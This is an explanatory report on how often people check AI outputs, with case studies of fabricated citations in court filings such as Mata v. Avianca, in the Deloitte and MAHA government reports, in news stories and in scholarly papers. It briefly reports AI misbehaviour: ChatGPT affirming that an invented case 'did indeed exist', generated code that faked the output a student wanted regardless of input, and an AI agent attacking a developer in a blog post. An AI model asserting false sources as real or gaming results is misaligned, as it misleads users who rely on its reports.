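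One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and assumed a citation was reliable because it seemed to come from the National Health Service. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, the student found that it described a method for talking to people in distress, and began to doubt the claim. Until then, the student had been judging the claim by whether it sounded logical.

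*Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared ChatGPT and Google for learning. In three reflections, participants said they intended to verify information, but none described doing so.

### Trust and checking

Surveys and recorded behaviour give different results on whether people who trust AI check it less. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often click the links, compared with 20% of people who distrusted them. Two studies of recorded behaviour, one by Yazan and colleagues and one by Agarwal and Sen, found that people who trusted AI checked it less.

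The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click the links to read more rather than to check the answer, or that those who click may come to trust the answers because the sources support them. People who distrust the summary may instead skip it and go straight to the ordinary results. They would count as not clicking the links, even though they didn't rely on the summary.

Pyae found no detectable relation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (a correlation of 0.01), and concludes that checking can be a routine that people keep up whether or not they trust the system. One participant wrote that they usually trusted the chatbot but always checked it. But when Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to all ten rating questions, the correlation moved to −0.12 (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.04), which is compatible with no relation but also with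 a modest tendency for people to check less the more they trust chatbots.

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI, for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Workers reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. But the survey counted setting goals, adapting the output and verifying it all as critical thinking, and people may not notice all the thinking they do.

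### The reasons people give

People most often say that whether they check depends on the stakes. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, a quarter of the participants said they decide by considering what would happen if the answer were wrong. For example, they checked material for a university essay but not trivia. This is roughly how people should decide under the cost-benefit model, although they can only consider consequences they foresee.

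**Lack of knowledge** can make people more or less likely to check. One of Ryser's participants was more likely to look something up when unable to judge the answer from memory. Others didn't know enough to suspect a problem, and one explained, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable". In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot were more likely to visit non-AI pages.

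Several people said they check when an answer looks strange. This saves effort and will catch some errors, but not the ones that look ordinary.

**Past errors** make only some people more careful. About two thirds of Ryser's participants said they had encountered false AI answers, yet 49% said this had not changed their trust. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*. Of these, 35 mentioned hallucinations (made-up statements) as a risk, and 31 said they verify outputs outside the AI. Viana and colleagues say that failures prompt people to start checking. Checking probably also leads people to find more failures.

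Lack of time is the most familiar reason for not checking, and a citation can make it feel safe not to check. One student in Seymour and colleagues' study didn't want to spend more time opening a cited page when the answer had already given them what they needed. When Pyae asked people what would make them confident enough to stop double-checking, the most common request was for sources. A well-known name can also make checking feel unnecessary. According to Reeves, about a third of users feel no need to click when they completely trust the cited source, and about the same share feel no need to when they completely distrust it.

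Some people stop using AI for a task because checking its output takes too much effort. Among the graduate students, 22 had done this for at least one kind of work. One stopped using language models to find research papers because sorting out the fake ones would "take me as much time or more" than an ordinary search. Surveys of how often people check don't capture this, because someone who has stopped using AI for the riskiest tasks has fewer outputs to check and less need to check the rest.

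Another student in the study by Viana and colleagues had stopped noticing what the AI's code did. The student had asked ChatGPT for code to draw a graph and accepted it because the result looked right. The code contained a function that generated the output the student wanted to see, and the student discovered this only because the graph stayed the same whatever data went in.

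## Fabricated citations in court filings

Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist sometimes have to explain under oath what they did and didn't look up. Court records can therefore show more about a skipped check than a survey or a browsing log. But these records are a one-sided sample, because they include a filing only after someone has caught the error.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known of these records is Judge P. Kevin Castel's June 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart hit his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an international treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year time limit.

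Steven Schwartz did the research and wrote the response. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed it. Their firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, and the firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

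His first prompt asked ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT produced names, citations and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued.

Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases through the firm's research service. He also looked for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals court decision, and couldn't find it. His testimony leaves open whether he searched for it before the first filing or only before a later one. He knew that free websites would display a decision if he entered its citation. LoDuca read the draft for style and grammar but looked up none of the cases, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. LoDuca filed it on 1 March 2023 under penalty of perjury.

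Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but thought the cases might be unpublished or hard to access, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up."

The court searched too and failed to find several of the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely claiming to be on vacation, then filed copies or excerpts of eight and said he couldn't find the ninth. The lawyers later acknowledged that six of the eight did not exist. Reading the excerpts would have been enough to raise doubts, because *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. A second invented decision cites itself as a precedent.

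Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case did "indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He gave the court conflicting accounts of when he had asked and why.

Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted the mistake in March or April.

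So LoDuca skipped the check entirely, while Schwartz made one and explained away the result. A failed search can mean that the case doesn't exist or that the database is incomplete. Suppose that a database lacks 30% of real cases, and a lawyer believes that ChatGPT invents 1 citation in 1,000. After a failed search, that lawyer should put the chance that the case is invented at

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.30) = 0.003, or 0.3%

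A lawyer who started at 10% would end at 27%. If the database lacked only 1% of real cases, the two figures would be 9% and 92%. A failed search in a limited database therefore does little to correct someone who is sure that the tool can't invent cases. That excuse became much weaker in March, when the other side's lawyers couldn't find the cases either.

### How to check a citation

An American case citation gives the volume and page where a decision is published. ChatGPT cited *Varghese* as 925 F.3d 1339, meaning page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which publishes federal appeals court decisions. When the judge looked up that citation, he found a different case.

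*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free way to check legal citations. The user pastes a citation into CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, and the site opens the matching case if it has one. Software developers can use another version to check every citation in a brief against a set of more than 18 million citations.

This check establishes only that a case exists. Hicks lists three kinds of error that it misses:

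- The case may not support the point, which takes a careful read to discover.
- A later court may have overturned it. Lawyers look this up in a citator, a service that usually requires a paid subscription.
- The argument may hurt the client, which only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can judge.

As a rough estimate, pasting in a citation and glancing at the result takes less than a minute, so a lawyer could confirm that 20 cases exist in under 20 minutes. Reading each case for 15 minutes would take five hours. The three minutes assumed in the earlier cost-benefit example are more than enough to confirm that a case exists, but far too short to read it.

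Checking that each cited case exists would catch about half of the errors that courts have recorded. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026) reports that a company called LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors. About 53% were invented cases, 26% misdescriptions of real cases and 20% false quotations. A lawyer can find a false quotation fairly quickly by searching the text of the case for it. A misdescribed case is harder to spot because, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, it may concern a related area of law and seem correct on a quick skim.

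Even the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis briefly contained an invented case, *Varghese*, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The judge had attached the text of the case to his order as a warning, and both databases loaded it in full and added links to the citations inside it, some of which led to other fake cases. They replaced the text with an image within days.

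### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public list of court decisions about AI-invented material. According to its own page, it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, usually citations. It leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions.

The list had 99 cases in May 2025, when Hiltzik (2025) wrote *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*. By late December it had about 712, roughly 90% of them decided that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company, reports that it showed 2,184 on 10 October. The latest figure, 2,334, is from *Meet the researcher tracking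 hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), a profile of Charlotin published on 23 November.

Charlotin's database grew by an average of about five decisions a day between late December and 10 October. A separate count supports its general scale. Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning on decisions that discuss unverifiable citations, and in early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 889 such decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw. Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases at the time.

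Most people who filed the invented material had no lawyer. Hicks puts the number of cases involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, somewhat over a third of the total. In the United States, lawyers accounted for about 40% in June 2026. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group makes, so these shares don't show that lawyers are more careful.

Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 111 that together flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. There were 7 such decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. In 87 of the 111, people representing themselves had filed the fake cases. In 29, the court didn't establish whether AI was the source, so a few of the errors may be ordinary mistakes or older kinds of fraud.

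The count of 211 fictitious cases is probably too low, because 54 of the 111 decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying them. If all 211 come from the other 57 decisions, those average 3.7 each, and the same average across all 111 would give about 410. Macintosh Zheng is developing a tool that checks citations, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but others can check his count against the public decisions he used.

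### Which lawyers file them

Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used Charlotin's database to study 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. The lawyers came from 129 firms or government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers.

Pfefferkorn describes the American profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would probably account for most of the cases even if all lawyers were equally careful. To tell whether lawyers in small firms are more careless, we would need to know what share of AI-assisted filings come from those firms. Small firms may also find checking harder, because they are less likely to have a colleague free to check citations and some, like Schwartz's, don't pay for a full database.

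Large firms have made the same mistake. According to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, apologised to a federal judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, including false passages attributed to real cases. Judges have also questioned citations and quotations from Department of Justice lawyers.

Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of these, 18 involved some version of ChatGPT and 6 involved Westlaw's AI tools. These figures can't show which tool is more reliable, because they don't include how many lawyers used each one without incident.

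### What lawyers told the courts

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of cases in which a lawyer formally explained or apologized. Lawyers most often blamed their assistants. One in Indiana had three days to file a brief, gave the job to a paralegal, and said he had no time to review the draft carefully. One in Florida was handling an appeal for free in an area of law he didn't know, so he hired a freelance paralegal and filed the draft without looking at the authorities it cited.

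Others said they hadn't known that AI tools invent cases. A lawyer in South Carolina blamed "haste and a naïve understanding of the technology". A few did know. A lawyer in Washington, DC, admitted ignoring the Lexis AI tool's warning to check its citations, having never had a problem with the tool. Lawyers in Michigan said they normally verified everything but had missed some errors when their internet connection failed shortly before a midnight deadline.

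These explanations fit the cost-benefit model quite well, but the lawyers gave them while asking judges for leniency. A lawyer who took a chance that nobody would check the citations had a strong reason to claim ignorance or illness instead, so the records probably understate how many lawyers knew the risk.

The simple model leaves out delegation. The person who signs a filing may assume that the person who drafted it has checked the citations, while the drafter assumes that the signer will. Each then has a reason to skip the check.

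### Cases that failed in other ways

In an Arizona case described by 404 Media, a lawyer and a supervising staff attorney trusted a brief writer because of her "professionalism and prior performance". The judge found that most of the authorities in the brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. Experience with a colleague is reasonable evidence about that colleague's own research, but much weaker evidence once the colleague starts using a new tool, which the supervisor may not know about.

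In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a local lawyer was supposed to work alongside a colleague from outside the court's district. According to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026), the local lawyer failed to participate meaningfully in the case despite a warning. The court permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims and ordered the local lawyer to pay more than $14,000 of the other side's costs and the visiting lawyer to pay more than $80,000.

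A lawyer in Louisiana told the court that she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, a research product that includes AI, and hadn't realised that it could produce fictitious authority. She couldn't supply the research history because another lawyer, who had produced the citations, was suspended from practice, so the record doesn't prove that Westlaw's product invented them. But she was wrong to assume that a legal product must be safe. Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering, according to a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library. Newer versions may do better.

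Some lawyers have kept filing fabricated citations after being caught. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who had filed them in more than one case, including William Panichi, a family-court lawyer whom courts reprimanded in four cases within 30 days. He may have written all four filings before the first reprimand. In a New York appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer's opening brief cited six cases that don't exist. After the opposing lawyer pointed this out, the lawyer's later papers cited more, including a reply brief that acknowledged "a serious error", bringing the total to 23 fake citations.

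*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes another lawyer in Louisiana, whose law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer can't have thought that errors were rare, since he had just seen several. He seems to have believed that Claude could check its own work.

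Judges have made the same error in their own rulings. Bloomberg Law reports that Senator Chuck Grassley criticised two federal judges in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings. In letters to Grassley, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey attributed the errors to an intern's use of ChatGPT, and Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi attributed them to a law clerk's use of Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual review. An invented citation in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief, because lawyers and other courts may rely on the ruling.

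### Sanctions

Penalties for lawyers have risen since *Mata*. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge wrote that they usually fell between $1,500 and $5,000, according to Bloomberg Law. The first four penalties in the table, all described by UIC Law Library, were much larger, but courts have also imposed smaller ones, as the last two rows show:

| Case | What the court imposed |
|---|---|
| *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, December 2025 | $59,500 from a lawyer and a firm towards the other side's legal fees |
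| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, 2026 | $15,000 from each lawyer, plus more than $30,000 in legal fees and double costs |
| *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, March 2026 | A three-month suspension from the court and more than $47,000 in legal fees |
| *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, March 2026 | More than $55,000 in legal fees and a recommendation that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent |
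| Louisiana lawyer who used Claude, May 2026 | $1,000 and a three-hour course |
| Hawaii lawyer who trusted a hired colleague | $100 |

The large awards are not typical. LawDistrict counted about $1.15 million in recorded monetary sanctions. Charlotin's database had roughly 1,100 American cases from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so if the two sources cover the same cases, the average is about $1,000 per case. Even if only 40% of those cases involved lawyers, and they paid the whole amount, the average would be about $2,600 per case. A lawyer may also lose clients or the case, and a published order will come up whenever someone searches for the lawyer's name.

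Judges seldom fine people who represent themselves. In New York, Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counted at least 13 cases in a year, six of them involving people without a lawyer, and found no large fines for non-lawyers. This leniency is easy to defend because someone without legal training may not know that an AI tool can invent a case. It also means fines do little to deter the group responsible for most of the recorded cases.

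In June 2025, the High Court of England and Wales dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It said that guidance to the profession was not enough on its own and that it wanted heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make lawyers comply with it.

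### Certification rules

Some courts now require people to certify that they have checked their citations. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library. Ontario requires parties to certify that every case they cite is authentic. Canada's Federal Court requires parties to disclose AI use, but disclosure doesn't show whether any citation is real.

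*Mata* gives reason to doubt that a signature is enough. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing already certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law. LoDuca also signed his under penalty of perjury, but he had looked up nothing. Florida's wording is more specific than Rule 11's, which makes it harder for a lawyer to claim to have misunderstood what to check, but a lawyer could still sign the new statement without reading it.

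Macintosh Zheng has a different objection. A person who doesn't know that AI tools invent cases will certify in good faith that the cases exist. This is a strong argument against a bare certification, though courts could partly address it by explaining the problem on the form and linking to a free look-up tool. The signer would then learn about the risk when checking is easiest.

### Have the responses changed behaviour?

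Warnings did not stop the number of cases involving fabricated citations from growing in 2025. By then *Mata* had been in the news for two years, and the American Bar Association had issued a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. The warnings may still have had some effect, because far more lawyers were probably using AI, and the number of cases might have grown faster without the warnings.

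The number of recorded cases seems to have started falling in 2026. According to Robert, Charlotin has recorded 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The drop from the first quarter to the third is about 19%.

Part of the drop may come from delays in finding decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390 of the 2,334 cases, which leaves 944 for earlier years if the quarters go by decision date. The database had only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025, so roughly 230 of the older decisions, about a quarter, were added later. If the third quarter of 2026 is incomplete to a similar degree, its final count could be about as high as the first quarter's or higher.

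If the fall is real, better AI models could explain it without any change in how people check. Charlotin mostly credits improved models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* offers some support from outside the law, describing an analysis, not peer reviewed, in which recent models almost never cited non-existent academic sources. A lawyer who checks nothing would file fewer fake cases today than in 2023 just by using a newer model.

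Some errors may also have changed form. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Looking up the citation doesn't catch these, and opposing lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. Recorded cases could therefore fall while unnoticed errors increase.

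A few individual cases provide more direct evidence of changed behaviour, but only in the form of promises. A Texas lawyer told the court that his staff must now give him a printout of each cited case with the relevant passage marked. This is a good procedure because his staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. It is not known whether he still follows it when a deadline is close.

### What the count leaves out

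The number of recorded cases depends on how many AI-assisted filings there are, what share contain an invention, how often someone catches it, and how often a catch ends up in the database. None of these is known. Take the 800 or so cases that involve lawyers. One million AI-assisted filings could produce that number if 1.6% contained an invention and 5% of those reached the database:

1,000,000 × 0.016 × 0.05 = 800

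Ten million filings could produce it if only 0.08% contained an invention and 10% of those reached the database:

10,000,000 × 0.0008 × 0.10 = 800

Fabricated citations are twenty times as common per filing in the first case as in the second. A commentary in Fortune (2025) called these cases outliers, and Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many, all things considered. They may well be right, but we can't tell from the number of cases.

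The database also can't show how often lawyers check citations. A lawyer who looks up 20 citations, finds that two are fake and deletes them leaves no public record. Everyone in the database either didn't check, checked badly or ignored the result.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, gives three reasons why the count of such decisions is too low. Many fabricated citations go unnoticed, judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings don't appear in the usual databases. The Hawaii lawyer who paid $100 told 404 Media that other local lawyers had also been sanctioned, but that nobody would find the cases without knowing what to search for.

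People also have more reason to look for fake citations than they did in 2023. Opposing lawyers have learned that they can ask for their fees when they expose one. Judges have begun to criticise lawyers who miss fake citations in the other side's papers, and in at least two cases refused them fees or other relief, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier (2026). Currier also quotes another press report about lawyers who collect the worst examples and post them online. All of this would increase the count even if filings contained no more fake citations than before.

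eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains the growth, because in that case people should also have found many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a weak argument. Judges and opposing lawyers read a brief closely while the dispute is going on, and almost nobody goes back to check the citations in a case that ended two years ago.

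Cases could also go unrecorded more often. In December 2025, when he was adding five or six cases a day, Charlotin told Bloomberg Law that keeping up the list was "really starting to feel a bit too much". Judges may also stop writing about fake citations as they become routine.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by drawing a random sample of filings from public court records and looking up every citation. That would measure how often filings cite non-existent cases, including when nobody had noticed. Comparing Florida with similar states before and after May 2026 would give a first estimate of whether the new rule works. The Free Law Project already has an archive of federal filings and software that can check citations in bulk, but a study of the Florida rule would need state court filings, which are harder to collect.

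## Fabricated citations in government reports, journalism and scholarship

A lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent who gains by exposing it, but government reports, news articles and research papers usually have no such opponent. Several people, such as co-authors, clients, reviewers and editors, could still look up the references. In the cases below, they all missed the invented sources, and often a reader or the supposed author noticed them instead.

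### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare, for example by pausing their payments. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025, and the department published it that month. The report cost A$440,000.

Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of them, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released along with its letters to Deloitte:

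- The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford on six different pages. She confirmed that neither exists.
- It cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that also doesn't seem to exist.
- It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used it to support a point about software design. According to the journalist, the article argues against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

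The report also contained an invented quotation from a well-known court case about automated welfare debts. According to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, it attributed the quotation to two paragraphs that the judgment doesn't contain, and misspelled the judge's name. In a further email, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations pointed out that in three places the case citation belonged to an unrelated migration case. Anyone who looked up that citation would have found the wrong case.

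The department had relied on Deloitte's quality assurance. After the errors came out, it still left the checking to Deloitte, asking for a "personal assurance" that the firm would verify the corrected report before handing it over.

Deloitte admitted more about its use of AI to the government than to the public. On 2 September it wrote to the finance department that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department had agreed only to AI tools for analysing computer code, and complained that Deloitte had never told it AI was the cause. Deloitte's list of changes to the published report mentions only the agreed use. Rudge took that disclosure to mean AI had done the core analysis, but the letters suggest that the fake references came from using AI to complete citations.

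Tadros and Karp also cite an anonymous source who said that Deloitte's internal review blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI. AI and human error could both have contributed, since a person had to accept what the tool produced.

Deloitte sent corrected versions on 26 September, and the department put the new report online a week later. Deloitte said the findings and recommendations had not changed. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price, and Deloitte agreed.

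Checking the citations would have cost far less. GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, counted 141 citations in the report and judged 19 to be hallucinated (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). At three minutes each, looking up all 141 would have taken about seven hours and cost around A$3,500, even at A$500 an hour.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

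On 22 May 2025 a US presidential commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. It cited more than 500 studies, according to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s "MAHA" report contained nonexistent studies*. A week later the news site NOTUS reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) that at least seven of these studies did not seem to exist.

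The reporters contacted people named in the references. The MAHA report listed one of them, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, as lead author of a paper on adolescent anxiety. She had researched the topic but had never written that paper, according to WORLD's *MAHA report cites nonexistent sources, news outlet says*.

The report's errors in citing real studies were sometimes a bigger problem, because a database search would not have exposed them. Fortune (2025) quotes Mariana Figueiro, whose study the report cited on screen time and children's sleep. The study was about college students, and the report named the wrong journal. PolitiFact classifies the seven problem citations differently from NOTUS, as four invented titles and three papers whose findings the report mischaracterised.

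The White House replaced all seven citations within hours, two with real studies by the same authors and five with completely different references. NOTUS noted that it wasn't clear whether the replacements supported the claims. If a claim stays the same when its source is replaced that quickly, it probably didn't come from that source. Dyer (2025), in *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*, found that the corrections introduced new errors.

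Nobody in the government has confirmed that AI was involved. The White House press secretary called the problems "formatting issues" and referred questions about AI to the health department, which didn't reply to PolitiFact. PolitiFact considers generative AI the likely cause, but it infers this from the kind of error. The evidence of AI use is weaker than in the Australian case, where the firm named the tasks it had used AI for.

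Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a World Bank paper on obesity that contains at least 14 fake references.

### A reading list and a retracted news story

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. The authors were real and famous. The first entry was a climate novel that Isabel Allende never wrote. Readers noticed within about two days.

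A freelance writer produced the list for King Features, a syndicate that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed it too. The writer told 404 Media that he had used AI and had not checked the result this time, though he had checked on other occasions. The Sun-Times said its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. The paper did not edit it because it assumed the syndicate edited what it sold. King Features said the writer had broken its rules on AI.

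In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer whom an AI agent had attacked in a blog post. The article quoted sentences Shambaugh had never written, which he pointed out publicly. The site's editor acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. The reporter said he had been ill, had used AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, and hadn't compared them with the original.

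AI use was admitted in both cases. An editor can do either check, searching an online bookshop for a title or a blog post for a sentence, in well under a minute. But an editor who trusts the writer has no particular reason to do so, because a plausible invented quotation looks like a real one.

### How often research papers cite sources that don't exist

Five audits have searched scholarly papers systematically for fake references, so there are rates as well as individual cases. Shmatko and colleagues at GPTZero, a company that sells a reference checker, scanned papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined three language processing conferences over two years. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by the journal Nature and Grounded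 AI, which also sells a reference checker. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit, published in The Lancet, of biomedical papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

| Audit | Sample | How the auditors ruled out false alarms | Result |
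|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | Company staff checked each citation on the published list | 53 papers (1.1%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers | The researchers checked all 2,950 flagged papers | 0.28% of papers in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Over 4,000 publications from 2025, five publishers | Journalists checked the 100 most suspicious | 65 publications (about 1.6%) |
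| Topaz's team | About 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central | AI classification, validated on 500 records | 1 paper in 2,828 in 2023, 1 in 458 in 2025, 1 in 277 in early 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers | Subtracted the rate of unmatched references before ChatGPT | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in August 2025 |

The NeurIPS figure is probably an undercount of papers with faulty references. GPTZero says it found hundreds of hallucinated citations but listed only 100, and it didn't scan 449 of the accepted papers. Some of the listed citations are obviously fabricated, such as those to papers by "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". One NeurIPS paper contains 13 of the 100.

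However, GPTZero defines fabricated citations broadly. It counts real papers with garbled author lists, including one with two authors missing and one added. GPTZero also admits that its tool has a higher rate of false alarms than of missed errors, but doesn't give a number. Its staff made the final decision on each citation, and the company benefits when the problem looks large. But the list prints every citation, so anyone can check it.

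Sakai and colleagues do not sell a detector, and they describe more fully how often their software was wrong. The software compared the titles of references with several databases and flagged those without a close match. When the researchers checked the 2,950 flagged papers by hand, they confirmed a non-existent reference in only 295. In most of the others, the software had misread the reference or the database was missing it. The increase between the two years is still convincing, because they used the same method throughout and confirmed 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025.

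Some of the most suspicious publications in Nature's sample were also false alarms. Journalists checked 100 of them by hand and found that 22 had only genuine references, while 13 cases could not be settled. The true share of publications in the sample with an invalid reference is probably above 1.6%, because hundreds of others carried some risk and nobody checked them by hand. At a rate of 1.6%, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 would contain an invalid reference.

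A smaller audit of computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), suggests that the increase continued into 2026. It checked 464 candidates and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, the largest conference in the audit, hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Two estimates for the same archive

Zhao and colleagues don't decide whether any particular reference is fake. They count references whose titles match nothing in the databases, which was a fairly stable share until late 2022, and treat any increase since then as the work of language models. For PubMed Central, the increase had reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. Papers in their sample have about 51 references each, so that means

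10,000 × 51 × 0.0027 = about 1,380 fake references per 10,000 papers

Topaz's team studied the same archive and found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, according to HealthDay. The first estimate is about 27 times the second.

Part of the gap may come from references that Topaz's team didn't test. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the papers contained about 125.6 million references, but the team verified only 97.1 million. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article said the team had left out references without a working identifier, and those are likely to include many of the fakes. The untested references average about 11 or 12 per paper, so a fabrication rate of roughly 1.2% among them would account for the whole gap.

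Alternatively, Zhao and colleagues' estimate may be too high for this archive. If databases have become worse at covering what researchers cite, for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would count the real references they miss as hallucinated. Fields and papers with more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references, which is evidence that AI is involved but doesn't show that it explains the whole increase. Both audits support a steep rise since 2024, but the actual rate in biomedical papers could be anywhere within a very wide range.

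Most affected papers have only a few fake references. In Topaz's data, 91% had one or two, although one paper had 18 fake references out of 30. Zhao and colleagues also found that the increase came mainly from papers with a small share of unmatched references. One would expect this pattern if authors accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking each one. It also makes the problem harder to see than if a few papers were entirely fake.

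### Why reviewers seldom open references

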